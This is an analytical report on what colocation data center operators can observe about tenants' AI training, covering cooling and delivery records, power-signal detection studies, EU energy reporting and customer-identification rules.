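Before a tenant installs anything, the operator checks that the building can support it. According to Equinix's *Private Cage with kVA-Based Power*, every cabinet in one type of Equinix cage is rated for the most power it may draw, and the rating also indicates how much cooling the cabinet needs.

The documents that operators require for liquid cooling may not describe the servers. For small systems that release heat into the surrounding air, Equinix's *Cooling* requires a private cage, signed terms, a manual and specification sheet for the heat exchanger, and a safety data sheet for the coolant, but not a list of the servers. Equinix also audits how air moves through tenants' spaces, but its technicians ask permission before they enter a cage. Csquare reviews the servers' specifications before it provides liquid cooling, so it probably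 learns the chip model.

Older buildings can make even a small AI tenant stand out. Cologix lists power densities of 2.5 to 5 kilowatts per cabinet at many of its sites and up to 20 kilowatts at six of them, and it treats anything above 10 kilowatts as high density. One DGX H100 would exceed the listed density at most of these sites, so its owner would have to negotiate for more power. At the six densest sites, both servers from the earlier example could share one cabinet at their average load and would stand out much less.

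Operators can also learn something about the size of an installation from a floor-load approval, but little about its purpose. Cologix's limits range from 1,400 to 3,000 pounds per cabinet. A full rack of DGX servers with its coolant distribution unit can weigh more than 2,000 pounds, according to Nautilus, which would rule out many of these sites. Expedient's *Equipment Removal, Shipping, Receiving and Storage Policy* (2014) requires an engineering survey before a customer ships a loaded cabinet of more than 1,500 pounds. But heavy racks are not always for AI. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, warns colocation operators that its racks arrive full of equipment and can be heavier and denser than traditional ones.

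### Delivery records

Most delivery tickets identify boxes, so the operator has to infer what is inside. Cologix asks for the package type, carrier, tracking number, expected date, recipient and any special instructions. Its staff check the package count against the carrier's paperwork but do not open, inspect or inventory the packages. Packages over 50 pounds need written approval. An eight-chip server weighs several times that, but so do some ordinary storage systems. OneMind Services' *Hosting Colocation Policies and Regulations* requires 48 hours' notice and asks for account, ticket and cabinet numbers, which reveal even less about the contents.

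Equinix's *Inbound Shipments to an IBX* (IBX is the company's name for its data centers) also asks for the size, weight and number of boxes or pallets, and the destination cage number. Someone who knew the dimensions of common AI servers could use these details to make a good guess at what the shipment contains. Customers can pay Equinix to unpack the boxes, or ask it to scan and send them the bill of materials, which lists the shipment's contents and probably names the equipment. If the list is inside a box, choosing this service authorizes Equinix to open the box.

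Expedient collects more as a matter of policy. Its staff may inspect shipments on arrival and record visible serial numbers on equipment worth more than $1,000, which includes any AI server. When a customer removes equipment that it did not bring in the same day, Expedient documents the quantity, make, type, model and serial number. Both kinds of record identify equipment directly, and the removal records could be useful even after a project ends because they show which machines left and when.

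Cologix and Expedient both run ordinary colocation sites and keep delivery records, but only Expedient's records are likely to include a server's model or serial number. These policies contain no common industry standard, so an investigator would have to ask each operator what its tickets contain.

### Remote hands and cameras

Technicians who work on a tenant's equipment can learn things that sensors do not record. Cologix offers to install servers in racks, label them, take photographs, restart machines and type commands at a customer's request. At some sites its technicians can connect a screen to a server, or open a control session and share it so that the customer can work remotely. Telehouse's *London Docklands Campus Guide* (2023) covers checks on the software configuration of equipment and the replacement of parts.

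Any such job would probably reveal the model of a server, and a series of jobs could reveal how many the tenant has. A technician might also see the name of a training program on a screen. That would show that training was under way at that moment, but only if the customer had asked for help with the right machine. During these jobs, Cologix staff may not connect a company device to the customer's network or use a USB drive to copy the customer's files and logs. The ticket will probably describe the repair, and anything else the technician saw may go unrecorded.

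Cameras mainly help operators identify the tenant. Equinix's *Security Installs and Deployments* describes one standard camera inside each cage, pointed at the door, and a customer can pay to have the camera moved outside. In shared halls, the cameras cover entrances and aisles. Views of particular rows or cabinets are available by special order, so a tenant's machines normally get closer surveillance only if the tenant wants it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which also rents out colocation space, has cameras at cage entrances and at the ends of rows, according to its *COLO terms of service* (2025).

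Footage and badge records can show who visits a cage and when large equipment arrives. They might also reveal a tenant's own customers. When a tenant resells its space, Cologix gives badges to the tenant's customers but issues them under the tenant's name. It also requires visitors to sign in and show government identification. The records may therefore include the names of a customer's employees but not the customer's name, and someone would have to work out the connection. A cloud customer that never visits would not appear in them.

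### Cross connects and traffic

Cross connect orders show which parties a tenant connects to inside the building, but not what passes between them. Equinix describes the cables as "simply physical media, not circuits". Cologix routes every customer-ordered connection through its own meet-me room, where networks join, and manages all connections outside the customer's cage. It also forbids customers to connect to one another by Wi-Fi or mobile network within the building. It should therefore have a nearly complete list of each tenant's authorized connections.

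Cologix can check whether a cable is in use. When a customer closes its account, Cologix staff look for traffic in both directions and will not disconnect an active cable until the customer confirms that the traffic has stopped. The check shows whether there is a signal, but not the volume or content of the traffic.

The operator learns more when it also sells the bandwidth. Equinix sells virtual circuits, private connections that share its network. A copy of Equinix's technical specification at API Evangelist includes statistics on how much of a circuit's capacity a customer uses, calculated from byte counts in each direction over a stated period. Equinix needs these counts to manage capacity, and they do not include the data itself.

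Of all these records, connection records come closest to showing whether a run extends to other sites. If a tenant bought a virtual circuit between two Equinix buildings, Equinix would know both ends and how much data passed between them. Heavy traffic would still be ambiguous, as it is on any link between a large tenant's sites. If the second site belonged to another operator, the tenant would probably use a telephone carrier or its own fiber. Each operator would then see a cable leading to a network company, and only that company or the tenant would know where the data went next.

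### How operators use the readings

Operators have good commercial reasons to study power and temperature data, but identifying workloads is not usually one of them. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses such data to predict when an operator will owe a customer money. Service-level agreements (SLAs) set limits on conditions such as temperature, and the operator typically gives the customer a credit when it breaches them.

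Thapliyal, a researcher at Hitachi America, first uses language models to turn each contract into numerical rules. One example sets thresholds of 30 and 35 kilowatts for power averaged over five minutes. Others set ranges for temperature and humidity averaged over 15 minutes. A small neural network then uses the previous 30 minutes of readings from a customer's GPU racks to predict breaches about 30 minutes ahead. It divides the 30 minutes into 60 steps, which implies a reading roughly every 30 seconds, much more frequent than in Equinix's usual record.

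Thapliyal demonstrated the system in a partly simulated colocation site, using real readings that customers had supplied. The demonstration is evidence of what an operator could do with such data, but weaker evidence of what operators do now. The temperature predictions look too inaccurate for the job. Their errors had a standard deviation of about 6°C, while the example contract's thresholds for a warning and a serious breach are no more than 2°C apart. The power predictions were better relative to their thresholds, with errors that had a standard deviation of about 0.86 kilowatts, but they tended to be too low when the load rose sharply.

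The system's inputs are power, temperature, humidity and the contract's rules, none of which identifies a job. When the predicted risk is high, the software can recommend that staff "Cap GPU training jobs", but someone would already have to know that the racks are training a model. In ordinary colocation the operator would also have to ask the tenant to slow the job down.

Frazão and Arnaud describe the same division in current practice. The building's management software holds data about power and cooling, the software that runs the computing cluster holds data about jobs and processors, and teams typically manage the two separately. When a circuit approaches its limit, the people who run the cluster may not find out until the building's staff tell them.

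Equinix and Nvidia have connected the two systems to shorten this delay. Equinix's facility readings now go to Mission Control, the Nvidia program that schedules jobs and monitors the machines, which gives the tenant a better view of the building. According to the article, a shared view is also meant to let Equinix's staff see how a cluster reacts to a fault, so some information may go the other way. However, the article describes in detail only the data sent from the building to the cluster, and it does not mention Equinix receiving the list of jobs.

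Equinix's AI Factory is an exception because it is a managed service. Customers own Nvidia equipment that Equinix's teams install, monitor and maintain. Those teams would know exactly what hardware the customer has, and their monitoring might let them distinguish training from inference.

### Whether dense AI equipment ends operators' ignorance

Nautilus, which sells cooling systems to data centers, argues that AI has changed the relationship between operators and tenants, because an operator whose tenant wants liquid-cooled GPUs becomes a "co-participant in the engineering solution", whether it wants to or not. If so, an operator with large AI tenants could no longer plausibly claim not to know what is in its building.

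The argument is convincing for hardware. Schulz and Ye explain that the customer, the equipment maker and the operator have to agree on temperature, pressure and flow, because a mismatch can reduce performance or prevent installation. The coolant passes through the operator's pipes and the customer's equipment, so both parties have to look after its chemistry. An operator doing this work for a one-megawatt cage would almost certainly learn roughly what the cage will hold. Nautilus has an interest in presenting cooling as a problem that operators must solve, but Equinix and Csquare describe much the same cooperation.

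An operator can infer much less from the cooling design about the job the hardware performs, since engineers design the cooling for the most heat the equipment can produce, whatever it runs. The planning talks may still reveal the tenant's intentions. Csquare begins by asking about a customer's "technology infrastructure goals and objectives", and a customer might well answer that it plans to train models. Csquare would then be relying on what the tenant said months before the machines arrived, and could not tell from the cooling design if the plan changed.

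Nautilus also advises operators to require 60 to 90 days' written notice of "material workload changes", so that engineers have time to prepare for denser equipment. The clause is not aimed at a tenant that switches the same servers to another job, such as training, because that would not require such preparation. Nautilus adds that most agreements not written for AI do not require approval for changes in cooling, so some operators may not have a clear right to review new hardware before it arrives.

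Smaller tenants can often avoid designing cooling jointly with the operator. Csquare offers air cooling for up to 50 kilowatts per rack, enough to run four DGX H100 servers (32 chips) near peak power. At that density, 1,000 H100s would fit into about 32 air-cooled racks, although the operator would need to plan the airflow and perhaps fit cooling equipment to the racks. Schulz and Ye consider air cooling insufficient for the newest and densest systems. But older accelerators remain useful, and a tenant with only sixteen H100s might need little more from the operator than a cabinet with a high enough power rating.

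## Experiments that detect AI training from power readings

Recognizing AI training from electricity use requires much more frequent readings than the 15-minute averages that colocation operators usually record. When many accelerators train a model together, their power use rises and falls regularly, often about once a second. In published experiments, software has used this pattern, or other electrical signals measured closer to the chip, to identify training with at least 96% accuracy. But none of these experiments took place at a colocation site. The whole-facility results come from simulations, and the single-chip results depend on access to the machines, which a colocation tenant controls.

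### Why training makes power rise and fall

A training run repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of data, work out how to adjust the model's parameters and combine their results. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that every accelerator must finish its share before any can start the next step. In this synchronous form of training, the accelerators all draw high power while they compute and less while they exchange results.

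During inference, power use usually varies irregularly instead of repeating at a regular rate. A chatbot service answers many requests at once, and its software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing.

The size of the swing depends on the job and the point of measurement. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, reports an 80% drop within milliseconds for a single H100. It estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model data center power with a smaller drop of about 30% during communication. In their model, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and the cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second.

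Some real jobs pulse much more slowly than once a second. The US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies logged the power of sixteen H100s while they fine-tuned a language model (trained a finished model further for a narrower purpose). Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, analyzed the logs and found a pulse about every ten seconds. The chips drew about 11 kilowatts for the first part of each step and 8.6 kilowatts for the rest. Part of the model sat in the servers' ordinary memory, and moving it to the chips and back took part of each step. "Once a second" is therefore a rule of thumb for large runs, and a detector that searches only near that rate would miss this job.

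Measurements from the power grid also suggest that a rhythm of this kind can travel beyond the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reviews measurements of large computing loads, including a year of fast grid readings from the utility Dominion. The readings contained a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook it for a grid stability problem, and only longer analysis traced it to data center workloads.

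### A simulated test at the facility meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether software could detect a large training run from a single meter on a facility's supply. They had no recordings from a real facility with many accelerators, so they simulated the recordings with Ko and Zhu's model. In half of the simulated recordings, one large training run accounts for 90% of the peak AI load, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the other half, an inference service replaces the large run and the small jobs remain. Because every recording contains some training, the software has to detect the large run specifically.

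A real run does not keep perfect time. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours, because all the other chips wait for it. Kimpson and colleagues handle this with a method from sonar, where analysts follow the changing hum of a ship's engine. Their software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 speeds between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score, where

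score = (total strength along the path − total change in speed) ÷ number of frames.

Strength is the logarithm of the oscillation's power relative to the median in the same frame, and each move to a neighboring speed subtracts one point. A training run produces a strong oscillation that drifts slowly, so a smooth path can stay on it and score well. Inference produces scattered peaks, and a path that jumps between them loses points.

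The team set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the recordings without a large run would trigger it. At that setting, the software detected every large run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs, but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted by about 0.4 hertz. Some operators try to hide their training, but most attempts failed in the simulations, and the most effective ones made training much more expensive.

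The results depend heavily on the meter, which must take at least two readings a second and average the power over no more than half a second for each. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With 20 readings a second but an averaging time of one second, it fell to 32%. If power rises and falls once a second, every one-second average covers one full cycle, so all the readings come out alike. Two readings a second are enough only for a simple meter that doesn't filter out fast changes before it samples. Many instruments do, and they would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of speeds.

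A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day for a tenant that ran only inference, because a day contains 288 recordings. An operator that monitored 100 such tenants would have nearly 300 false alarms a day to investigate. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the problem by combining evidence from many recordings before raising an alarm. With that rule, 2,000 simulated days without a large run produced three false alarms. At that rate, an operator with 100 tenants would see about one a week.

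Both rates assume that real tenants resemble the simulated inference service, which is the weakest part of the study. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model from descriptions of how such services work and did not check it against measured power. Published measurements support the training model better, but Ko and Zhu could not test it numerically because companies keep facility recordings private. The team plans a test with real accelerators and an external meter but did not yet have the equipment.

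The simulation also assumes that the rhythm passes unchanged from the chips to the meter. Data center companies increasingly want to remove this rhythm, because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an account by engineers who run such a cluster, reports that load-smoothing software completely removed the training pulses. The power supply in *EasyRider* works inside the rack and spreads each sudden drop over tens of seconds. A tenant could install either for ordinary engineering reasons, which would make its training undetectable by this kind of test. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the smoothing equipment and the accelerators. In colocation, that point may be inside the tenant's rack, where the operator would need permission to install anything.

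### Measurements closer to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 openly available AI models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They trained software on recordings of some of the models and tested it on recordings of others. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

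The clearest sign of training came at the end of a step, when the chip writes the new parameter values. Memory speed probably limits this task, so the processor is briefly less active. The probe cannot register changes slower than 34 hertz, so it could not detect the once-a-second rhythm. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training leaves a recognizable electrical trace, but it does not confirm the signal in the facility simulation. The software worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, which is still about 39,000 a second.

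*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, read only once a second. The counters report power, temperature, memory use, processor activity, clock speeds and data traffic. The data come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center accelerator. The software separated training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labeled about 3% of the other workloads as training. When trained on data from eight of the GPU models and tested on the ninth, it still classified at least 99.4% of undisguised workloads correctly.

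One reading a second is enough from a chip's counters but too slow at the facility meter, because the counters measure much more than power. For example, a training job fills and uses a chip's memory differently from an inference job, and that difference lasts for minutes. In both chip-level studies, accuracy fell on some workloads that the researchers had deliberately disguised.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns what permitted work looks like in the supply current of one H200 and reports anything else. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, although it had never been given an example of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When a type of permitted work was missing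 from them, the software either raised constant alarms or missed training altogether.

An ordinary colocation operator could not use any of these chip-level methods on its own. The probe that measures current has to go inside the tenant's server, and the tenant runs the software that reports the counters and could alter it. Kimpson's method also requires the tenant to declare its workloads and demonstrate them, which none of the published colocation contracts requires. An operator that manages its customers' servers, however, could collect the counters as part of routine maintenance.

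### What a meter on a tenant's circuit could detect

Power readings from the tenant's circuits are the only signal an operator could collect without touching the tenant's machines. Training is easier to detect on a circuit that serves one tenant than on the supply to the whole building, because fewer other loads obscure the regular rise and fall in its power draw.

In Parshall's analysis, the power draw of sixteen H100s swung by about 2.4 kilowatts in each step. Parshall puts this at 9% of the site's total load, but that total includes cooling, which in colocation is normally on the operator's side of the meter. The servers alone would draw about 16 kilowatts, so the swing would be about 15% of the load on the tenant's own circuits. On a meter for a one-megawatt hall, it would be about 0.24%, and ordinary changes in other tenants' loads could easily mask it.

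A large tenant would be easier to detect at either point. If the power draw of 1,000 H100s rose and fell in sync, with the same relative swing, the total would vary by about 150 kilowatts. In the facility simulation, the software still found the main training run when that run made up a fifth of the AI load and smaller training jobs made up the rest. That is encouraging for a hall with one dominant tenant, but the simulation did not include the mix of businesses in a retail colocation hall.

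Reading speed is the greater obstacle. For a smooth wave that repeats f times a second, a meter that averages over T seconds retains this share of the swing:

share retained = |sin(πfT)| ÷ (πfT).

When power swings once a second, a half-second average keeps about 64% of the swing and a one-second average removes it. A 15-minute average keeps at most about 0.04% of a swing near that speed, so the 150-kilowatt swing would shrink to about 50 watts in a one-megawatt load, far too little to notice. Five-minute readings and the 30-second readings in Thapliyal's demonstration remove it almost as completely.

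Software cannot recover the rhythm from these records. Parshall explains that an electricity meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, but adds up the results and stores only the total for each interval. Some utility meters can store or transmit faster readings if the utility configures them to, and the circuit meters in colocation buildings may include similar models. Meters that cannot do this would need to be replaced.

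Even a company with a strong interest in frequent power readings may not take them often enough for every detection test. The engineers of the 100-megawatt cluster use power readings to keep electrical equipment within its limits, and their system polls the most important devices as often as every three seconds. Polling at that rate could reveal a ten-second pulse like the one from the sixteen H100s, but the test that Kimpson and colleagues designed needs readings about six times as often. A colocation operator has less reason to pay for such frequent readings, since neither billing nor safety requires them.

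### The rhythm at one site of a split run

In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Parshall describes how this works in DiLoCo, a well-known method of this type. Between exchanges, a site repeatedly processes data, calculates changes and updates its copy, as in an ordinary run. If several accelerators at the site work on that copy, they still have to wait for one another at every step.

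One site of a split run should therefore show the rhythm of its own local steps. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured power at a site taking part in a split run. The nearest evidence comes from the sixteen H100s, a small cluster of the kind such a run might use, but they were running an ordinary job in one place. Their ten-second pulse also falls outside the range of speeds that Kimpson and colleagues search, although longer frames could extend that range.

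A very small site might show a weaker power rhythm, because much of the variation comes from accelerators waiting for data from one another. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, drew about 370 watts and varied by only a few watts from step to step. Exchanging data between sites could add longer pauses, which a slower meter might record. These pauses would be less visible if the accelerators kept working while the data travelled, but the power studies do not test this.

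If a developer synchronized several campuses at every training step, their power draw would follow a common rhythm. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting this pattern on a simulated grid. In a low-communication run, sites don't synchronize between exchanges, so the local rhythm of each site's power draw would not link it to the others. Two sites could have different chips and step lengths, and each would look like a separate, smaller job.

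### What a positive result cannot show

An alarm from the facility-level test means that the load repeats in a way that resembles training. To check how often other repetitive loads would be mistaken for training, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model and ran them through three classifiers that use more information than the original score. Each classifier labeled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. The loads included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, an unstable power controller and an inference service that received requests in regular bursts. Real inference can also be periodic, such as when a company runs a finished model over a large archive in equal batches.

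The A100's power management also produced a rhythm, oscillating at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever the chip's load varied. Dominion's 0.40 hertz cycle falls within that range, which shows how hard it is to identify a cause from frequency alone. This source of error should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers in separate chips are not synchronized. With 10,000 chips, a synchronized training signal would be 10,000 times as large as with one chip, while the combined signal from the controllers would be only about 100 times as large.

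Chip-level tests also produce false positives, which matter more when training is rare among the tenants. Suppose an operator applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 1,000 workloads, of which ten were training. At the published error rates, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about 30, so only a quarter of the alarms would be right. If half of the workloads were training, about 97% of the alarms would be right. The classifier could therefore be useful in a hall full of AI tenants but mostly a nuisance in a general retail site.

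A positive result also says little about the size of the run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An outside meter measures none of these, so the same power reading is consistent with very different amounts of computation. The study estimated how much undeclared work could run alongside declared work and still be consistent with the power reading. Based on measurements of A100s, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, so the power reading set no useful limit. With much more access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to about 6% of capacity. Chip count and running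 time still limit the total computation, but an operator can calculate that limit without detecting any rhythm in the power readings.

A meter also cannot show whether the training is allowed. That depends on the law, the contract, the developer's identity and sometimes the total computation in the run. CoreWeave's lease with Applied Digital permits "general datacenter use", so an alarm in a hall leased under it would not by itself suggest wrongdoing.

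A training run's total compute is especially hard to judge from one building. Under the earlier assumptions, a one-megawatt site that trains for 30 days performs about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its power readings could look the same whether that was a complete run or one-fiftieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

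## What surveys and reporting rules obtain from operators

Power readings reveal little about what a building's computers are for, so a government might prefer to ask the operator. Several governments already collect energy figures, customers' identities or information about AI chips, under rules written for energy policy, cybersecurity and export control. Few of the questions concern what the computers do. India's rules come closest to covering this, because they require data centers to record why each customer hired the service.

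### Energy returns in the European Union

The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which remains in force, requires the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough power for about 500 H100s, to file a return every year. The regulation explicitly covers colocation operators, even though they own none of the servers. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), an industry group, advised operators that the duty applies whether or not their country has written it into national law.

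The return identifies the site, its owner and its operator, but it has no field for tenants' names. Most of the figures describe the building, such as its floor area, water use and waste heat. The operator measures the electricity that reaches the computing equipment and reports one total for the entire site for the calendar year. A month-long training run would be hard to find in that total. One megawatt of accelerators running at full power uses 720,000 kWh in 30 days, about as much as 82 kilowatts of ordinary servers use in a year.

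Operators must also report installed IT power, the sum of the rated power of all the servers, storage and network equipment on the site. Calculating it would normally require an inventory of every tenant's machines. An operator that cannot determine the figure may instead report the largest computing load the building can support. It can take that number from the building's design documents without knowing what equipment its tenants have installed.

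A regulator could combine the two figures into a rough measure of how busy a site is:

average load = annual IT energy ÷ (installed IT power × 8,760 hours).

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by outside consultants of the first returns, gives a median capacity of 1,287 kilowatts and a median annual energy use of about 5.4 million kWh. Together they imply an average load of about 48% of capacity, although the two medians may come from different sites. This is consistent with the Uptime Institute's (2025) rule of thumb that computing equipment typically draws 40% to 60% of its rated power.

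A hall of accelerators that trained models all year would probably have a much higher average load, but so would a busy inference service or a bitcoin mine. In a retail building, the other tenants' servers would lower the average. The measure is also a poor guide to how heavily tenants use their processors, since an idle server still draws power. If the operator reported the building's capacity instead of the equipment's rated power, the ratio mainly reflects how full the building is.

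The returns could still help a regulator decide where to look. Under the earlier assumptions, a 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP at one site needs about 50 megawatts. Only 55 of the sites in the first returns reported more than 10 megawatts, so the regulator would have few candidates to check. If a developer split the same run among fifty one-megawatt sites, the regulator would have to consider 457 sites, most of which probably house ordinary business computing.

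### Server capacity and network traffic

The line on server capacity comes closest to covering what tenants have installed. The operator must add up the performance ratings, from a standard test called the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), of at least every server that arrived after the regulation took effect in June 2024. To complete this line accurately, someone has to know how many servers of which models each tenant has.

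Under the regulation, a colocation operator may extrapolate to all its new servers if it has data on those that account for at least 90% of their total installed power. In the first two reporting rounds, an operator that could not gather enough data could also report on only part of a site, as long as it estimated the share of floor space the report covered.

Operators may also collect figures from their tenants through an anonymous internal system. An operator could then report a correct total for the building to officials, as the regulation requires, without learning which tenant owned which servers.

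The reported capacity figure might not reveal a large group of accelerators. According to the European Commission's assessment, it may have failed to capture the performance of servers built around GPUs. The Uptime Institute considers the ratings of ordinary and GPU servers incompatible and recommends reporting them separately, with GPU capacity in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Under this system, 1,000 H100s would add about 2 million teraflops at 8-bit precision to a site's reported capacity. A regulator could then identify large AI installations fairly easily, but still would not know whether they were training models.

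The regulation also requires operators to report the capacity of a site's network connections and the total data that entered and left its computer rooms during the year, in exabytes (billions of gigabytes). They may use figures from tenants or telephone companies. Operators do not report where the data went, so if a run were split between two sites, their totals would not show that they were linked. The Commission's assessment suggests that later versions of the scheme could reconsider whether to require traffic figures, because none of the four efficiency measures depends on them.

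### How tenants responded

Equinix told its tenants to supply the server and storage figures required under the Energy Efficiency Directive (EED), according to *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025), an article by the Uptime Institute's research director for sustainability. However, Equinix asked for each server's performance per watt instead of the performance figure the regulation requires. One server and a thousand identical servers have the same performance per watt, so that figure alone can't be used to determine the size of an installation.

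Even a correct request depends on the tenant's cooperation. The Uptime Institute reports that some tenants refused to provide capacity and traffic figures, saying they had no legal duty to share them. Some also rejected contract clauses that would have required them to do so. When tenants do answer, the operator cannot check their answers. The institute concludes that the requirement is "unworkable in practice".

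The largest cloud companies objected most strongly to reports on buildings where they are the only tenant. Dietrich writes that several of them told their colocation operators not to report any data for such buildings. The annual total for a single-tenant building describes that tenant's operations rather than a mix of many tenants' machines. The largest AI tenants are likely to be in wholesale buildings of this kind, so the reports are most informative for the sites where tenants have the strongest reason to withhold them.

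One operator told the Uptime Institute that it was thinking of requesting the data in a general letter to tenants, in the hope that nobody would answer. Dietrich attributes the remark to frustration with unclear definitions, which is plausible because an operator gains little from figures it can neither verify nor add up. The remark is also a rare documented example of an operator that would prefer not to know. These accounts come from conversations with operators, so they show that the problems occurred but not how common they are.

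### The first round of returns

In the EU's first reporting round, 770 data centers took part, about 35% of an estimated 2,199, according to the European Commission's assessment. Colocation sites made up 54% of those that reported. The assessment has no data from six member states, while Germany supplied 335 of the reports, partly because its national law applies to data centers from 300 kilowatts. The 35% is not a true compliance rate, because the estimated total includes an unknown number of sites too small to report and relies partly on a directory of voluntary listings from operators.

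The assessment gives several reasons why data centers did not report. Some countries submitted data late or had no working collection system, and some operators had trouble uploading their files. Colocation operators also often lacked access to performance data about the servers they housed, and confidentiality clauses could prevent them from sharing what they had. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a site had anything unusual to hide.

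Many of the returns that did arrive contained implausible figures. The consultants divided each site's annual energy by its installed power to find how many hours the site would have had to run at full load to use that much energy. About 31% of the results fell outside the plausible range, including some above 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. A regulator would have to correct these errors before using average load to identify sites that might be training models.

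The assessment's completeness figures cover energy, water, heat and floor area, but not server capacity or traffic. For example, 96% of the returns had a valid figure for the energy used by IT equipment, which an operator can read from its own meters. The contrast with Uptime's account of server capacity suggests that reporting works much better when operators can measure something themselves than when they have to ask their tenants.

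Individual reports normally stay confidential. The Commission sees all of them, each member state sees those from its own territory, and the public sees only totals and averages. The Netherlands is an exception because its law led it to publish the reports it received in 2024. The Uptime Institute says operators fear other countries will follow. According to its review of the Dutch reports, one colocation operator had combined nine data centers into a single report, so none of them could be examined separately.

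### Proposed changes to the European scheme

The Uptime Institute recommends moving the duty to report server capacity and traffic from the colocation operator to the company that runs the servers. Tenants would report directly to the European database for each building where their equipment had a rated power of at least 200 or 250 kilowatts. They would also be legally responsible for mistakes and omissions.

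Dietrich similarly proposes that each tenant report under a unique but anonymous identifier. The proposal is meant to improve energy statistics, but it would also let officials learn more about split runs. Under the current scheme, each operator files a separate return for each building, and nothing links one tenant's machines across operators. With tenant-level returns, the same identifier would appear for every building where the tenant had enough equipment. Officials could then see that one company had accelerators at ten sites, though not that it was using them together. If the tenant were a cloud provider, its customers would still be missing from the returns.

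The European Commission has concentrated on energy labels so far. By December 2025 it had begun to consider changes to the reporting rules, and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had sent comments. On September 21, 2026, the Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The scheme applies to individual sites above 500 kilowatts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to examine the regulation, and the Commission expects the first labels in 2027.

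A draft label that the European Commission (2026) circulated in the spring includes the data center's name, type, operator and location, all taken from the existing returns. Labels would therefore make more information about individual buildings public, but these items do not identify tenants or their equipment. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). An efficiency standard would give operators another reason to learn about their tenants' machines, which use most of the electricity.

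### An American energy survey

The United States has had more trouble collecting such data. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners' electricity use. A mining company and a trade group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Mining sites resemble colocation sites in some ways, and Core Scientific has run both. The episode suggests that operators in the United States may challenge even questions about electricity, which are much less sensitive than questions about workloads.

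### Rules on identifying customers

Know-your-customer rules concern the tenant's identity. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should use companies that supply computing power as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. These companies would verify their customers' identities, keep records and sometimes check what large customers are running. The proposal applies to companies that provide the computers, so in colocation the duties would usually fall on a tenant such as CoreWeave.

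In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable AI model. The proposed definition of these services covers products that supply processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice, typically without managing or controlling most of the underlying hardware.

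The definition probably excludes ordinary colocation, because the tenant controls the hardware. It would be odd to describe a locked cage full of the customer's own servers as a computing resource supplied by the building's operator, though an operator that sells bandwidth arguably supplies "networks", and the word "typically" leaves some room for interpretation. This changes if the operator also rents out servers, even when each customer gets a whole machine.

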